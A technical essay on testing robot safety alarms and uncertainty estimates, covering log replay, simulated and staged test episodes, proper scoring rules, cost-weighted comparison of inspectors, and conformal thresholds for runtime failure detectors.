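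An alarm threshold set on recorded insertions has the same weakness. Engineers choose it using pictures of a pin on its proper path, but the controller needs it most after the pin has left that path. Changing the threshold also changes the data, because a stricter threshold makes the arm withdraw and take a second picture more often, so more of the pictures come from the withdrawn position. New cases are then no longer exchangeable with the held-out ones, and a conformal guarantee based on the old log no longer holds, even if the housings, the lamps and the worker stay the same.

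### What engineers can and cannot learn from a log

A log contains the results of only the decisions that the controller made. Suppose engineers want to know whether a new alarm would be better than the old one, so they run it on recordings of 10,000 insertions that the cell logged with the old alarm.

| | Old alarm stopped the arm | Old alarm let the arm continue |
|---|---|---|
| New alarm would stop | 100, outcome unknown | 150, of which 30 jammed |
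| New alarm would continue | 200, outcome unknown | 9,550, of which 10 jammed |

The new alarm would have missed the ten jams in the bottom right cell. It would also have let the arm continue in 200 insertions that the old alarm stopped, and nobody knows how many of those would have jammed. The total number of misses is therefore between 10 and 210, too wide a range for choosing an alarm.

The engineers can narrow the range by letting the arm continue after a random fifth of the old alarm's warnings, though only when the warning is about a housing and not a hand. About 40 of the 200 disputed insertions would then run to the end. If four of them jam, the engineers would estimate 20 jams among all 200, which brings the new alarm's total to about 30. The test would ruin a few housings, which cost €12 each.

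Replaying a log works better when the people or objects in it would have behaved the same way under the other decision. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) relied on this in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*. They mounted a depth camera at working robot cells in two companies and recorded people's positions over several shifts. In each cell, a laser scanner already stopped the robot whenever someone entered a protective field. The researchers replayed the recorded walks against fields of different sizes and counted the stops each field would have caused, separating people working at the cell from people passing by.

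A smaller field causes fewer stops, but the robot then has to move more slowly or brake harder to stop in time. The researchers recommend the field that loses the least time. For field $j$, the loss is

$$L_j = r_j\,T_{\text{stop}} + \frac{v_0 - v_j}{v_0}\,T_{\text{slow}}$$

where $r_j$ is the rate of stops, $v_j$ is the highest speed that the field allows and $v_0$ is the robot's normal speed. The costs of a stop ($T_{\text{stop}}$) and of slow running ($T_{\text{slow}}$) are both in lost time.

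In the assembly cell, the arm needs a distance of 1.00 m at full speed and, by the same calculation, about 0.60 m at half speed. If half speed adds 2 seconds to each of the 960 episodes in a shift, the plant loses 1,920 seconds. Each stop takes 8 seconds, so the smaller field saves time only if it prevents more than 240 stops a shift. Engineers could count passers-by in a week of recordings, but would have trouble guessing the number that closely.

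For one of the two real cells, Bajrami and colleagues proposed reducing the distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across both cells. The researchers call their values indicative because they come from only two cells. Confidentiality agreements prevent them from publishing the full data, so nobody else can repeat the replay. The method also assumes that people would have walked the same way past a different field, which is plausible for someone crossing the hall but less so for the operator, who waits for the arm to finish before moving.

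### Five sources of test episodes

Logs are only one source of episodes, and each of the others gives up something that a log provides.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Danger | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs of real work | Highest, with conditions that nobody planned | Low per episode, but hazards are rare and need labels | No more than the work itself | None |
| Staged hazards with dummies | Real arm and sensors, artificial person | Hours of lost production | Low for people, some for the equipment | Good if the dummy follows a fixed path |
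| Randomised physical scenes | Real arm and parts, in situations from the engineers' list | High, because someone resets every scene | Low behind a fence | The mix of scenes, but not each exact scene |
| Simulation | Limited by the models of contact, light and people | Low once the model exists | None | Exact |
| Perturbed simulation suites | Simulated scenes with changes that the makers chose | Very low | None | Exact, even between laboratories |

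Real work produces few episodes for the effort involved. *How reliable is robotic manipulation in the real world?* (Howe and Liu, 2025, *Science Robotics*) addresses reliability outside the laboratory. *On realizing autonomous transport services in multi story buildings* reports that a mobile robot that opens doors and rides in elevators succeeded in 88.6% of 79 tasks in a care home for the elderly and 80.0% of 40 tasks in the researchers' own office building. The difference could be due to the doors, but with so few tasks it could also be chance.

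Simulated suites have no such shortage. Many researchers test on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks for robots that follow written instructions. The best policies succeed in well over 90% of them, but *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) attributes such scores largely to policies memorising the training set. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered the object layout, camera viewpoint, robot's starting pose, instruction, lighting, background and sensor noise. Their suite has 10,030 tasks, according to *See What Matters* (2026). Success fell from 95% to below 30% under modest changes, and the policies were especially sensitive to the camera and starting pose. Changing the instruction had little effect because the policies tended to ignore it.

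Policies have improved since then. The method in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeds in 69.7% of the tasks with a changed camera viewpoint, 66.0% of those with a changed starting pose and 98.3% of those with new lighting.

Such a suite lets two policies attempt identical tasks, so neither can benefit from easier ones. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compares policies on the same 1,506 altered tasks. In one pairing, the new policy alone succeeded on 71 of the tasks with a changed camera, and the baseline alone on nine. In a second pairing the counts were 31 and 28, so the improvement under camera changes depended on the underlying network. Engineers can't compare policies this exactly on a bench, because the first attempt moves the parts.

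However, a disturbance that the makers rate as severe may be no harder for the robot than a mild one. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) applies each kind of change at three levels. For one version of the robot model GR00T, success fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the shift in the camera's pose grew. With distracting objects, success rose from 72% at the first level to 81.5% at the third. The level also doesn't indicate how dangerous the situation would be.

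A plant could use a suite like this to check whether an uncertainty estimate responds to changed conditions at all. If success falls from 95% to 30% when the camera moves, the stated chance of failure should rise from about 5% to about 70%. But none of the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus involves a person reaching into the workspace, and the share of tasks with a moved camera is unrelated to how often someone knocks the camera in a factory.

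### Three service robots in public places

In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and tested robots where people would meet them. The study ran from 2023 to 2025 and covered three robots: one that recommends books in a public library, one that picks up litter in parks and one that sweeps a pedestrian underpass. Each team proposed measures of its own robot's task performance, quality of interaction, safety and economic viability. A panel revised these measures at a workshop, then tested each robot for a day under controlled conditions and later for a day in a public place.

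Fifteen people from seven institutions served on the panel, including roboticists, psychologists, safety experts and business economists. Between four and seven attended each event. Only one person attended every event and briefed the others each time to keep the assessments consistent.

| Robot | Controlled test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| Library | 35.7% of the dialogue score, from one conversation | 43.2%, from one conversation |
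| Park | Two runs, seven items missed in each | 16 of 23 items in one run, 15 of 15 in another |
| Underpass | 19 of 20 pieces of dirt, 13.5 m² a minute | 14.5 m² a minute, but it spread the coffee instead of removing it |

The numbers aren't comparable across the robots because a dialogue score, a litter count and a swept area measure different things. They aren't very informative about each robot either. The rise in the library robot's score comes from comparing one conversation before with one after, and the visitor in the second didn't use every function. The park robot collected everything in its second public run, but that run was on gravel, where bottle caps lie on the surface. In the first run, some were embedded in the grass. The researchers also didn't keep systematic records of software versions, so nobody could repeat the tests exactly.

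Most of the misses in the first park run happened because the robot steered around people and never reached the litter near them. The robot's own actions determined what it saw, so a test on stored pictures of litter would have missed the problem.

The safety tests were more repeatable. Existing test pieces for industrial sensors represent adult workers, so the panel made simple shapes representing a hiking pole, the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill, and a five-year-old child standing and squatting. The park robot's camera detected the test pieces in most trials but missed the grill leg in at least one. That camera wasn't part of the robot's certified protection, which relied on a bumper.

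The panel ended the safety tests after the controlled phase because the robots hadn't changed. That is a weak reason, since the researchers describe the same robots as continuously developed, and the surroundings had certainly changed. A camera may not work the same way in a park as on artificial grass, though a bumper probably will.

Memmesheimer and colleagues conclude that sites should share a procedure for choosing and documenting measures instead of a fixed set of measures, and that good results on other measures must never offset poor safety. Robot competitions and laboratory comparisons, by contrast, fix the task and the scene so that results can be compared, but a robot can do well in them and still fail in a park.

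The litter test suggests a way to get some of both. The panel laid out a known number of items in a real park, so it knew what the robot should have found. The robot's log for the 41-minute run listed 219 items, against the panel's 23, because it included existing litter and rotten leaves that the software misclassified as cigarette butts. Only the panel's count could provide a hit rate. In the assembly cell, engineers could similarly mix 30 housings with measured burrs into an ordinary shift, without telling the worker which ones.

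### Recordings of people near robots

Engineers can't arrange real injuries, so data on dangerous encounters come from actors or simulation. For *LiHRA* (2025), Plahl, Katranis and colleagues used a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, to record a person and a robot arm in a laboratory. They also recorded the arm's joints and the exact positions of the person's head, hands and shoulders. The person took boxes from the robot, polished boxes that it held, or stood nearby. Each activity has a safe version and a dangerous version that includes one staged collision.

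The dataset contains 4,431 labelled lidar scans, or about seven minutes of recording at roughly ten scans a second, and includes three collisions. That is far too few to estimate how often an alarm misses such collisions, since an alarm that misses half of them would still catch all three one time in eight. Plahl and colleagues offer the data for developing and comparing methods of monitoring risk, and the precise body positions make it valuable for that.

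The collisions may also differ from real ones. The researchers told the actor to behave as if the robot had struck by accident, but someone who expects a blow may tense up or turn away too obviously. Bajrami and colleagues instead recorded workers and passers-by over whole shifts, but they report no collisions.

Simulation can produce as many episodes of people getting in a robot's way as a test needs. *HRIBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned model to generate human movements and contains 13 tasks with more than 650 episodes. In some, the person gives the robot a cue or works with it, and in others an "Intruder" disrupts its work. The researchers trained three robot policies on part of the data and tested them on ten unseen variants of each task.

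The best policy succeeded in 53% of the episodes with cues and 50% of those with joint work. With an intruder, each of the three policies succeeded in only 10%. They often carried on with the original plan after the person interfered, although they still performed the steps in the right order. This suggests that the policies handle disruption badly, but a tie on so few variants doesn't show that they are equally safe.

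Of 2,000 generated movements, 786 passed the researchers' checks. Most of the reasons for rejection are sensible, such as a body passing through a table. However, the researchers also removed episodes with invalid camera visibility. This makes the tasks a fairer test of the policies, but in a real robot cell, a hand that the camera can't see is among the most dangerous cases.

Liu and colleagues write that HRIBench "should not be treated as a real-world safety evaluation", because simulated people lack the variety of real ones and the simulation only approximates contact. In a small trial with a real arm, adding simulated training data raised the number of successes from 3 to 13 out of 30. So policies learn something useful about real tasks from the simulation, but the trial measured task completion, not safety.

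### Biases to record with the episodes

Even a complete log of ordinary work is misleading if the worker prevents some of the failures. Suppose 30 of 10,000 insertions jam, and the worker presses stop in another 80 because the pin looks crooked. Without the worker, the jam rate would have been between 0.3% and 1.1%. If engineers count the 80 stopped insertions as successes, they will record 80 false stops for an alarm that fired just before the worker acted each time. If they delete those insertions, they remove many of the hardest episodes. They should keep them in a separate category, with the time and reason for each intervention, and report how the alarm's score changes when all 80 count as failures or all count as successes.

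Logs of failed episodes are also the most likely to go missing. A collision may cut the power before the computer saves the log, or someone may delete a log that looks broken. If 100 of 10,000 episodes fail and half of their logs disappear, the failure rate appears to be about 0.5% instead of 1%. The controller can make missing logs detectable by numbering each episode and storing the number before the arm moves. A missing log then leaves a gap in the numbering, and engineers can compare the gaps with the repair records and the contents of the reject bin.

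Staged hazards can be too easy to recognise. If a rubber hand always comes from the left on a stick while three engineers watch, an alarm can respond to the stick, the direction or the onlookers rather than the hand. Engineers should also stage harmless episodes with the same stick and onlookers, but keep the hand out of the arm's path. If the alarm fires in those too, or if its score rises before the hand appears, it is probably reacting to the staging. Varying the glove, the direction and the timing helps, as does recording who was present.

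People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. In the underpass, Memmesheimer and colleagues found that many pedestrians kept their distance, partly because of the markings around the robot's work area. The library had few visitors during the test, which seemed to make users more self-conscious. In the assembly cell, a worker who knows a camera is recording may stop reaching in to straighten parts, and the log will then lack the hazard the engineers most need to study.

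Engineers can keep the camera running until people get used to it, and compare the first week's recordings with later ones. If the cell's safety scanner has counted stops for months, they can also compare the number of stops per shift before and after they installed the camera. If stops fell from 25 to 12 per shift and nothing else in the cell changed, that would mean the recordings show the worker being unusually careful. Recording people secretly is not a solution, and Bajrami and colleagues found that companies were already uneasy about data protection.

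## Scoring the decisions that an estimate changes

A plant that has collected suitable pictures and episodes can still choose the wrong system if it scores the results badly. Suppose two automatic inspectors examine the same 10,000 parts, 100 of which are defective. A person checks every part that an inspector flags, and always recognises a defect. All costs are given as multiples of the cost of one check. Each inspector has two threshold settings worth considering.

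| Inspector and threshold | Good parts flagged | Defects flagged | Checks | Defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, high | 2% | 90% | 288 | 10 |
| A, low | 60% | 98% | 6,038 | 2 |
| B, high | 10% | 80% | 1,070 | 20 |
| B, low | 40% | 98% | 4,058 | 2 |

Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of 0.950 for A and 0.901 for B, so A is better by this measure. But the plant pays for checks and missed defects, and its lowest possible total cost depends on how much a missed defect costs.

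| Cost of a missed defect | Lowest total with A | Lowest total with B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,288 | 3,070 |
| 200 | 2,288 | 4,458 |
| 500 | 5,288 | 5,058 |
| 1,000 | 8,038 | 6,058 |
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A finds the first 90 defects with very few checks. B finds 98 but needs 3,770 more checks, or about 471 for each of the eight extra defects. If a missed defect costs more than 471 checks, the plant should choose B over A. A can also find 98 defects, but each extra one takes 719 checks. In the last row, the plant does best to check every part and use neither inspector.

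The choice between A and B depends on the defect rate as well as the prices. In the assembly cell, a missed defect costs €400 and a check €2, a ratio of 200. A is better at that ratio in the table, which assumes that 1% of parts are defective, but the cell's defect rate is 3%. With 300 defects among 10,000 parts and the same detection rates, the totals are 6,464 for A and 5,374 for B, so B is better. The AUROC is the same at both defect rates.

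At a 2% miss rate, B passes 60% of good parts and A passes 40%. This comparison needs no prices, but a plant for which a missed defect costs only 100 would choose wrongly if it relied on it.

A plant may have a fixed number of checks per shift instead of a price for each check. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, because whether the worker checks one part then depends on all the others. The plant should count the defects that each of A and B finds within the limit. With 300 checks, A finds 90 defects and B finds about 22. With 4,058 checks, A finds about 95 and B finds 98.

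### The costs hidden in a general score

If an inspector states a probability of a defect for every part, a tester can score the probabilities directly. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster can't expect to improve its score by stating anything other than its actual estimate. Merkle and Steyvers explain in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule* that without this property, nobody can tell a good forecaster from one that exploits the rule.

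Suppose the real chance of a defect is 30%, and the penalty is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for defective, 0 for sound). Stating 30% gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but stating 0% gives 0.30, so the rule isn't proper. The Brier score is proper. It squares the difference, which makes the expected penalty 0.21 for stating 30% and 0.30 for stating 0%. The log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also proper.

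There are infinitely many proper rules, and they can disagree. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, linked all of them to simple decisions between two actions. Let $c$ be the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed defect. As with the cell's 0.5% threshold, a plant should flag every part whose stated probability $f$ is above $c$. Its loss, compared with a perfect decision, is

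$$L_c(f,y) = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{if the part is defective and } f \le c \\ c & \text{if the part is sound and } f > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

in units of one missed defect, where $y$ is the part's true condition. Every proper score is a weighted mix of these losses:

$$S(f,y) = \int_0^1 L_c(f,y)\, w(c)\, dc$$

Choosing a score therefore means choosing the weights $w(c)$, and so which cost ratios matter.

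| Score | Weight | Meaning for the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All at $c = 0.5$ | A needless check is as bad as a missed defect |
| Brier score | $2$ | Every value of $c$ from 0 to 1 matters equally |
| Log loss | $1/(c(1-c))$ | Values of $c$ close to 0 or 1 matter most |

Accuracy is only weakly proper. Reporting the probability one actually believes never lowers expected accuracy, but reporting any other probability on the same side of 50% gives the same expected accuracy. On the 10,000 parts, an inspector that passes every part has an accuracy of 99%, whereas A at its high threshold has 97.9%.

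The Brier score is better but still unsuitable for this plant. If a missed defect costs 100 times as much as a check, the plant should check any part whose estimated probability of a defect is above 1%. For a defective part, an estimate of 2% leads to a check, while an estimate of 0.5% lets the part through. The Brier penalty is only 3% higher for the second estimate (0.990 versus 0.960), but the log loss is 35% higher (5.30 versus 3.91).

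Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, call all three sets of weights pathological. They criticize the log loss for putting unlimited weight on extreme ratios, where one kind of error costs almost nothing and nobody needs an estimate, as in the last row of the cost table, where the plant checks every part anyway. Flores and colleagues view the log loss more favorably because it gives more weight to rare but serious errors. For the inspection example, the log loss is clearly preferable to the Brier score, though a score limited to the plant's own cost ratios would be better than either.

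*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores et al., 2025) describes David Hand's result that the AUROC of a calibrated system also averages over cost ratios, but weights them using the system's own outputs. Two inspectors' AUROCs can therefore reflect different assumptions about what a missed defect costs. The paper calls the resulting distribution of costs undesirable.

Schneider and colleagues prove that no such weights exist for the ECE. The loss from a wrong verdict on one part doesn't depend on the probabilities stated for other parts, but the verdict's effect on the ECE does. This is why overconfidence on five assemblies could cancel underconfidence on five others in the earlier example.

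They find a similar mismatch for predicted quantities, such as the position of a hole. If the penalty for a wrong position is the squared error and the penalty for deferring is fixed, the system should answer whenever its stated variance is no larger than the deferral penalty. Mean squared error matches this decision only if the deferral penalty is infinite, so it can't test an estimate meant to trigger deferrals.

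The choice of proper score can greatly change a ranking. When Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who had forecast the same 21 yes-or-no world events, the rankings by Brier score and log loss had a correlation of only 0.15. One forecaster came third by Brier score but last by log loss, because some very confident forecasts were wrong. Ten people are a small sample, but *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) also notes that different proper scores often produce different rankings.

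A tester can choose the weights directly. A common family uses

$$w(c) \propto c^{\alpha-1}(1-c)^{\beta-1}$$

where $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ sets the centre of the weights and larger values of both parameters concentrate them around it. It's easy to choose these the wrong way round. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$ to put more weight on overconfident predictions of success. In the formula above, however, with success in place of a defect, these values have the opposite effect. A system that gives a successful attempt no chance gets twice the penalty of one that is certain of success before a failure. A tester should therefore calculate the penalties for both extreme errors before adopting a weighted score.

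### A robot that acts or defers

Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, tested how much the choice of uncertainty estimate changes a robot's decisions. A network identifies what a person is doing from a short sequence of sensor data. The robot acts on the result if the uncertainty is at or below a threshold $t$, and otherwise defers. The expected cost per case is

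$$J(t) = C_{\text{err}}\, e(t)\, a(t) + C_{\text{def}}\,(1-a(t))$$

where $a(t)$ is the answer rate, $e(t)$ is the error rate among the answered cases, and $C_{\text{err}}$ and $C_{\text{def}}$ are the costs of an error and a deferral.

On EGO4D, a dataset recorded from the wearer's point of view, the network was wrong in 36.5% of cases. Among the 10% of cases with the least uncertainty, it was wrong in 19.9%. If the penalty is 1 for a deferral and 2 for an error, the average penalty per case is 0.73 when the robot always acts and 0.94 when it acts only on that 10%, so it should always act. If the penalty for an error is 10, the averages are 3.65 and 1.10, and always deferring is better than either, with an average of 1. Gaus and colleagues varied the ratio of the error penalty to the deferral penalty from 0.5 to 20, and the best threshold moved from accepting every case to deferring many.

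Gaus and colleagues compared seven uncertainty estimates. Four came from a single softmax output, two from dropout sampling with 30 runs, and one from an ensemble of three networks. On EGO4D, their AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones were between 0.647 and 0.673. One of the seven, softmax entropy, measures how evenly the probabilities are spread over the classes. When thresholds were set so that all the estimates had the same answer rate, the other six made the same act-or-defer decision as softmax entropy in 97.8% to 99.5% of cases. Gaus and colleagues conclude that the threshold matters much more than the choice of estimate once a network is accurate enough. The accuracy needed was about 33%, 58% and 70% on their three datasets. Below those levels, uncertainty was only weakly and unreliably related to error.

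Some of this agreement is unsurprising because four of the estimates summarize the same softmax output. Two of those, least confidence and variation ratio, are normally the same number when calculated from a single output. Even with 97.9% agreement, the robot would act differently in about 39 of the 1,875 test cases, depending on the estimate used. The choice of estimate would matter very much if those 39 included the only case with a hand within the robot's reach.

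The researchers then simulated a robot that had to go left, straight or right through a narrow passage. A wrong choice could cause a collision, while a deferral made the robot wait at a fixed cost. Loosening the threshold so that the robot acted on its own more often raised the collision rate from 0.072 to 0.352 and the average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. Four of the estimates had nearly identical collision rates when compared at the same answer rate, about 0.40. Collisions and costs increased substantially when the robot's fallback was to go straight instead of waiting safely. The formula doesn't include this effect because it assumes that every deferral costs the same and that the fallback never fails.

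The simulation is minimal, and the researchers used no physical robot. They turned the seven activities into three directions by dividing each label's number by three and taking the remainder, so the activity had nothing to do with the passage. They describe the experiment as a check on the consequences of decisions, and warn that the findings may not extend to cases where some errors are worse than others or where errors build up over several steps. Both are normal in a robot cell, so the study gives good reason to test the threshold but only weak reason to skip comparing the estimates.

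Some of its figures for damaged inputs can't be right. With half the frames removed from the EGO4D sequences, the study reports that deferring cut the error rate from 38.8% to 11.5%, at a threshold set to answer 80% of undamaged cases. Without deferring, 388 of 1,000 damaged cases would be wrong. If the robot answered 800 and got 11.5% of them wrong, that would account for 92 errors, and the other 296 would have to fit into 200 deferred cases. The figures are consistent only if the answer rate fell to 69% or less, yet the average uncertainty barely changed. For iAssist, another of the datasets, the study gives a starting error of 3.47% but an accuracy of 93.5%, which implies an error of 6.5%. Neither improvement is reliable enough to cite until the researchers explain these discrepancies.

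The results for unfamiliar activities are more worrying for safety. When Gaus and colleagues left some EGO4D activities out of training, the network was more confident on those activities (average top probability 0.738) than on the ones it was trained on (0.663). Its AUROC for recognising an unfamiliar activity was 0.35, worse than guessing. A glove in a colour absent from the training data could cause the same misplaced confidence.

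### Forecasts of remaining life

Maintenance engineers have used unequal penalties for years. They forecast a machine's remaining useful life, the number of operating cycles before it needs servicing, and a forecast that is too long is usually worse than one that is too short. NASA's *Prognostics Data Challenge* (2008) set this task for simulated aircraft engines. If $d$ is the forecast minus the actual remaining life, the penalty for one engine is

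$$s(d) = \begin{cases} e^{-d/13} - 1 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (early)} \\ e^{d/10} - 1 & \text{if } d \ge 0 \text{ (late)} \end{cases}$$

and the score is the sum over all engines.

| Error in cycles | Penalty if early | Penalty if late | Late divided by early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 3.66 | 6.39 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 45.8 | 147 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2,190 | 22,025 | 10 |

*Calibrating Prediction Timeliness Through Multi-Objective Hyperparameter Optimization for Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2026) calls the formula a de facto standard, but the paper's text wrongly describes negative errors as late. A programmer who followed the text instead of the formula would penalize cautious forecasts more heavily than late ones.

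Because the penalty grows exponentially, one bad forecast can decide the result. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods for CMAPSS Datasets* (Ramasso and Saxena, 2014) gives the winner's total as 5,636 for 435 engines, an average of 13 per engine. A single forecast 87 cycles late scores about 6,000, more than the winner's entire total. The sixth-placed team had a lower mean squared error than the fourth- and fifth-placed teams, but its total was 50% higher than the fourth-placed team's. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* (2024) therefore recommends monitoring ordinary average errors as well.

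The winning entrants also adapted to the penalty, capping their longest forecasts to reduce the risk of being late. Ramasso and Saxena report that the organisers changed the distribution of remaining lives in the final test, partly to expose such caps. In *Review and Analysis of Algorithmic Approaches Developed for Prognostics on CMAPSS Dataset*, also from 2014, they found that ten of 40 studies used the 2008 score, more than used any other measure, partly because it was the only one with published competition results for comparison.

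The score also ignores stated uncertainty. Suppose an engine will need servicing after either 40 or 80 cycles, with equal probability. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is about 56 cycles, which is wrong in both cases. A plant that must not run the engine too long should service it before cycle 40, but it couldn't tell that from a forecast of 56. A system that stated both possibilities would be far more useful, but stating them would not improve its score.

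PHM Society's *PHM North America 2025 Conference Data Challenge* (2025), a later competition for the same kind of forecast, used a milder penalty. It squared the error, doubled the result for late forecasts and gave more weight to errors close to the event. A forecast 100 cycles late counted 25 times as much as one 20 cycles late, compared with about 3,400 times under the 2008 formula. An error with 100 cycles left counted five times as much as the same error with 900 left. Entrants still submitted single numbers without uncertainty estimates.

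The society's 2024 competition did score stated confidence. Entrants had to decide whether helicopter engines were faulty, with a heavy penalty for confidently calling a faulty engine healthy. They also had to give a probability distribution for each engine's torque margin, which is the percentage difference between its actual and expected torque. The score for the distribution was the height of its density curve at the true margin, scaled so that it could not exceed 1.

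Han, Liang and colleagues (2024) describe how they came second in the competition in *Assessing Helicopter Turbine Engine Health*. They prepared four distributions with a maximum height of exactly 1 and used the first that was wide enough to contain nearly all their simulated values. One was flat and one unit wide, so it got the full score whenever the true value was within half a unit of the forecast. For the fault decision, they replaced the usual log loss in training with a function based on the competition score. They write that this moved the focus away from well-calibrated probabilities.

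The team broke no rules, and its forecasts were accurate. But a maintenance planner who took the flat curve as the team's real uncertainty would be misled. Because the competition's score wasn't proper, entrants had a reason to state something other than their best estimate. A proper score with suitable weights can penalise dangerous errors more heavily without creating that incentive.

### Errors that change the planned movement

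How dangerous a moving robot's perception error is depends on what the robot does next. Suppose the cell's arm must slow down when a person is within 1 m. If the camera places a hand at 2.5 m when it's really at 2.2 m, the arm still moves at the right speed. If the camera places it at 1.1 m when it's really at 0.9 m, the arm keeps its speed when it should slow down. Only the second error is dangerous, but it adds less to an average of position errors because it is smaller.

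*Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) scores a self-driving car's object detection by its effect on the planner, the software that chooses the car's path. The planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and the score measures how much the planner's output changes. People without special training agreed with this score significantly more often than with the standard ones.

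*Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation* (2021) weights each error about a road user by how sensitive the car's planned motion is to that road user. When the researchers applied this weighting to a detector called Megvii, its result fell because some of its errors involved road users likely to affect the car's path.

A tester could apply the same idea to an uncertainty estimate by comparing the controller's decision with the one it would make given the true value. An error would count only if it changed the decision, and its cost would come from the plant's table. An alarm that comes too late to prevent harm would need a separate score.

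These scores depend on the planner, however. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) advises testers to verify the planner first and to compare scores only if they come from the same planner. If a fault made the cell's controller ignore hands behind the tray, errors about those hands would not change the planned movement and would count as harmless. A large change of plan can also be safe, such as going around a box on the left instead of the right. Testers should therefore report missed hands separately, whether or not the controller reacted to them.

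### Whether the costs are arbitrary

Many testers avoid cost-weighted scores because the costs are guesses. The plant estimated that a customer complaint costs €400, but the figure could easily be €150 or €900. Commonly used measures don't require such estimates. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of the conferences and the AUROC at the one on health.

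Accuracy also contains a cost ratio, and a rather implausible one for most factories, so leaving out the costs doesn't remove the problem. But the objection shows that a result for one exact cost ratio is of little use. Flores and colleagues propose averaging the loss only over a plausible range of ratios, partly in response to medical statisticians who had criticised the Brier score for including ratios that no doctor would accept. Schneider and colleagues similarly let the tester state which costs are likely, and report that the resulting scores matched the usefulness of decisions more consistently than conventional scores did.

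The plant can often choose between the two inspectors with only a range for the cost of a missed defect. If it believes that a missed defect costs as much as 100 to 400 checks, A is better throughout. B is better throughout a range of 600 to 1,000. If the range is 300 to 600, the choice depends on the exact figure. With every value in that range equally likely, A's average total is 4,788 and B's is 4,958. That difference is too small to settle a purchase, so the plant would do better to find out what its customer complaints cost.

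A tester who doesn't know the buyer's costs can publish the point where the ranking changes, which here is when a missed defect costs as much as 471 checks, at a defect rate of 1%. The tester should also publish the detection and false-alarm rates at each threshold, so that a plant with a different defect rate can repeat the calculation.

A range of prices works less well for injuries. If a crushed hand is priced at €60,000, the same as 5,000 scrapped housings at €12 each, an estimator can offset one crushed hand by preventing 120,000 false stops at €0.50 each. Few workers would accept that trade, and raising the price of a hand only changes how many prevented stops offset it. The test should report each class of severity separately. A plant can then rule out estimators that exceed its tolerated miss rate for hands, and compare the rest by the cost of false stops, scrapped housings and complaints.

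Reporting results separately also makes a bad one harder to hide, but the plant still has to set the cost range and the severity classes before it sees any results. Otherwise B's developer could truthfully report that its inspector does better at every cost from 500 to 1,000 and leave out the costs below 471.

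## Scoring robot alarms by whether they come in time

Separate counts of missed hazards and false stops don't account for when alarms occur. Suppose the arm needs 400 ms to stop, but the cell's controller raises an alarm only 50 ms before the arm presses a hand against the housing. A test that only checks whether each hazardous episode had an alarm counts this one as caught. Some researchers now give detectors extra credit for early alarms, but these scores still don't measure whether an alarm leaves enough time to prevent harm.

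### From a score to an alarm

A runtime failure detector calculates a score at every step of an episode and raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a threshold. Most recent detectors monitor policies that learned from demonstrations. Such a policy takes the latest images, generates a short sequence of movements called an action chunk, carries out part of it, and starts again with new images.

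*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a detector that combines two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the pictures are. To compute this score, the researchers train a network to reproduce the output of another network, which has random weights, on pictures from successful episodes. The two outputs nearly agree on familiar pictures and differ on unfamiliar ones.

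FIPER's other score measures how scattered the policy's proposed movements are. The policy generates a batch of action chunks from the same image, and the detector sorts the proposed positions into bins and calculates their entropy. Suppose that half of 30 proposals pass an obstacle 20 mm to the left and half pass it 20 mm to the right. Either route would work, and the entropy is low (0.69) because the proposals fill only two bins. If the proposals were spread evenly over ten bins between those two routes, many would hit the obstacle, and the entropy would be 2.30. Standard deviation would rank the two cases incorrectly, because it is higher for the two clear routes (20 mm) than for the even spread (about 12 mm).

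FIPER adds up each of its two scores over the last few steps and raises an alarm only if both totals are above their thresholds. This prevents an alarm when, for example, the lighting is new but the policy's proposed actions still agree.

### What the threshold guarantees

Engineers can set the threshold by split conformal prediction, as with the nine housings. The steps of one episode depend on each other, so they reduce each successful episode to a single number, its highest score. They then apply the same rule to these peaks to get the threshold $\lambda$. For 19 successful episodes and a permitted false-stop rate $\alpha$ of 5%, $\lambda$ is the highest of the 19 peaks.

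A new successful episode causes an alarm only if its own peak is higher than all of these, which happens one time in 20 if the 20 episodes are exchangeable. In general,

$$P\bigl(\max_t s_t > \lambda \mid \text{success}\bigr) \le \alpha$$

where $s_t$ is the score at step $t$. The bound applies to the whole episode, because the peak already takes every step into account.

But it is an average over possible sets of 19 episodes. A particular threshold has a $0.9^{19}$ chance, or about one in seven, of giving a false-stop rate above 10%.

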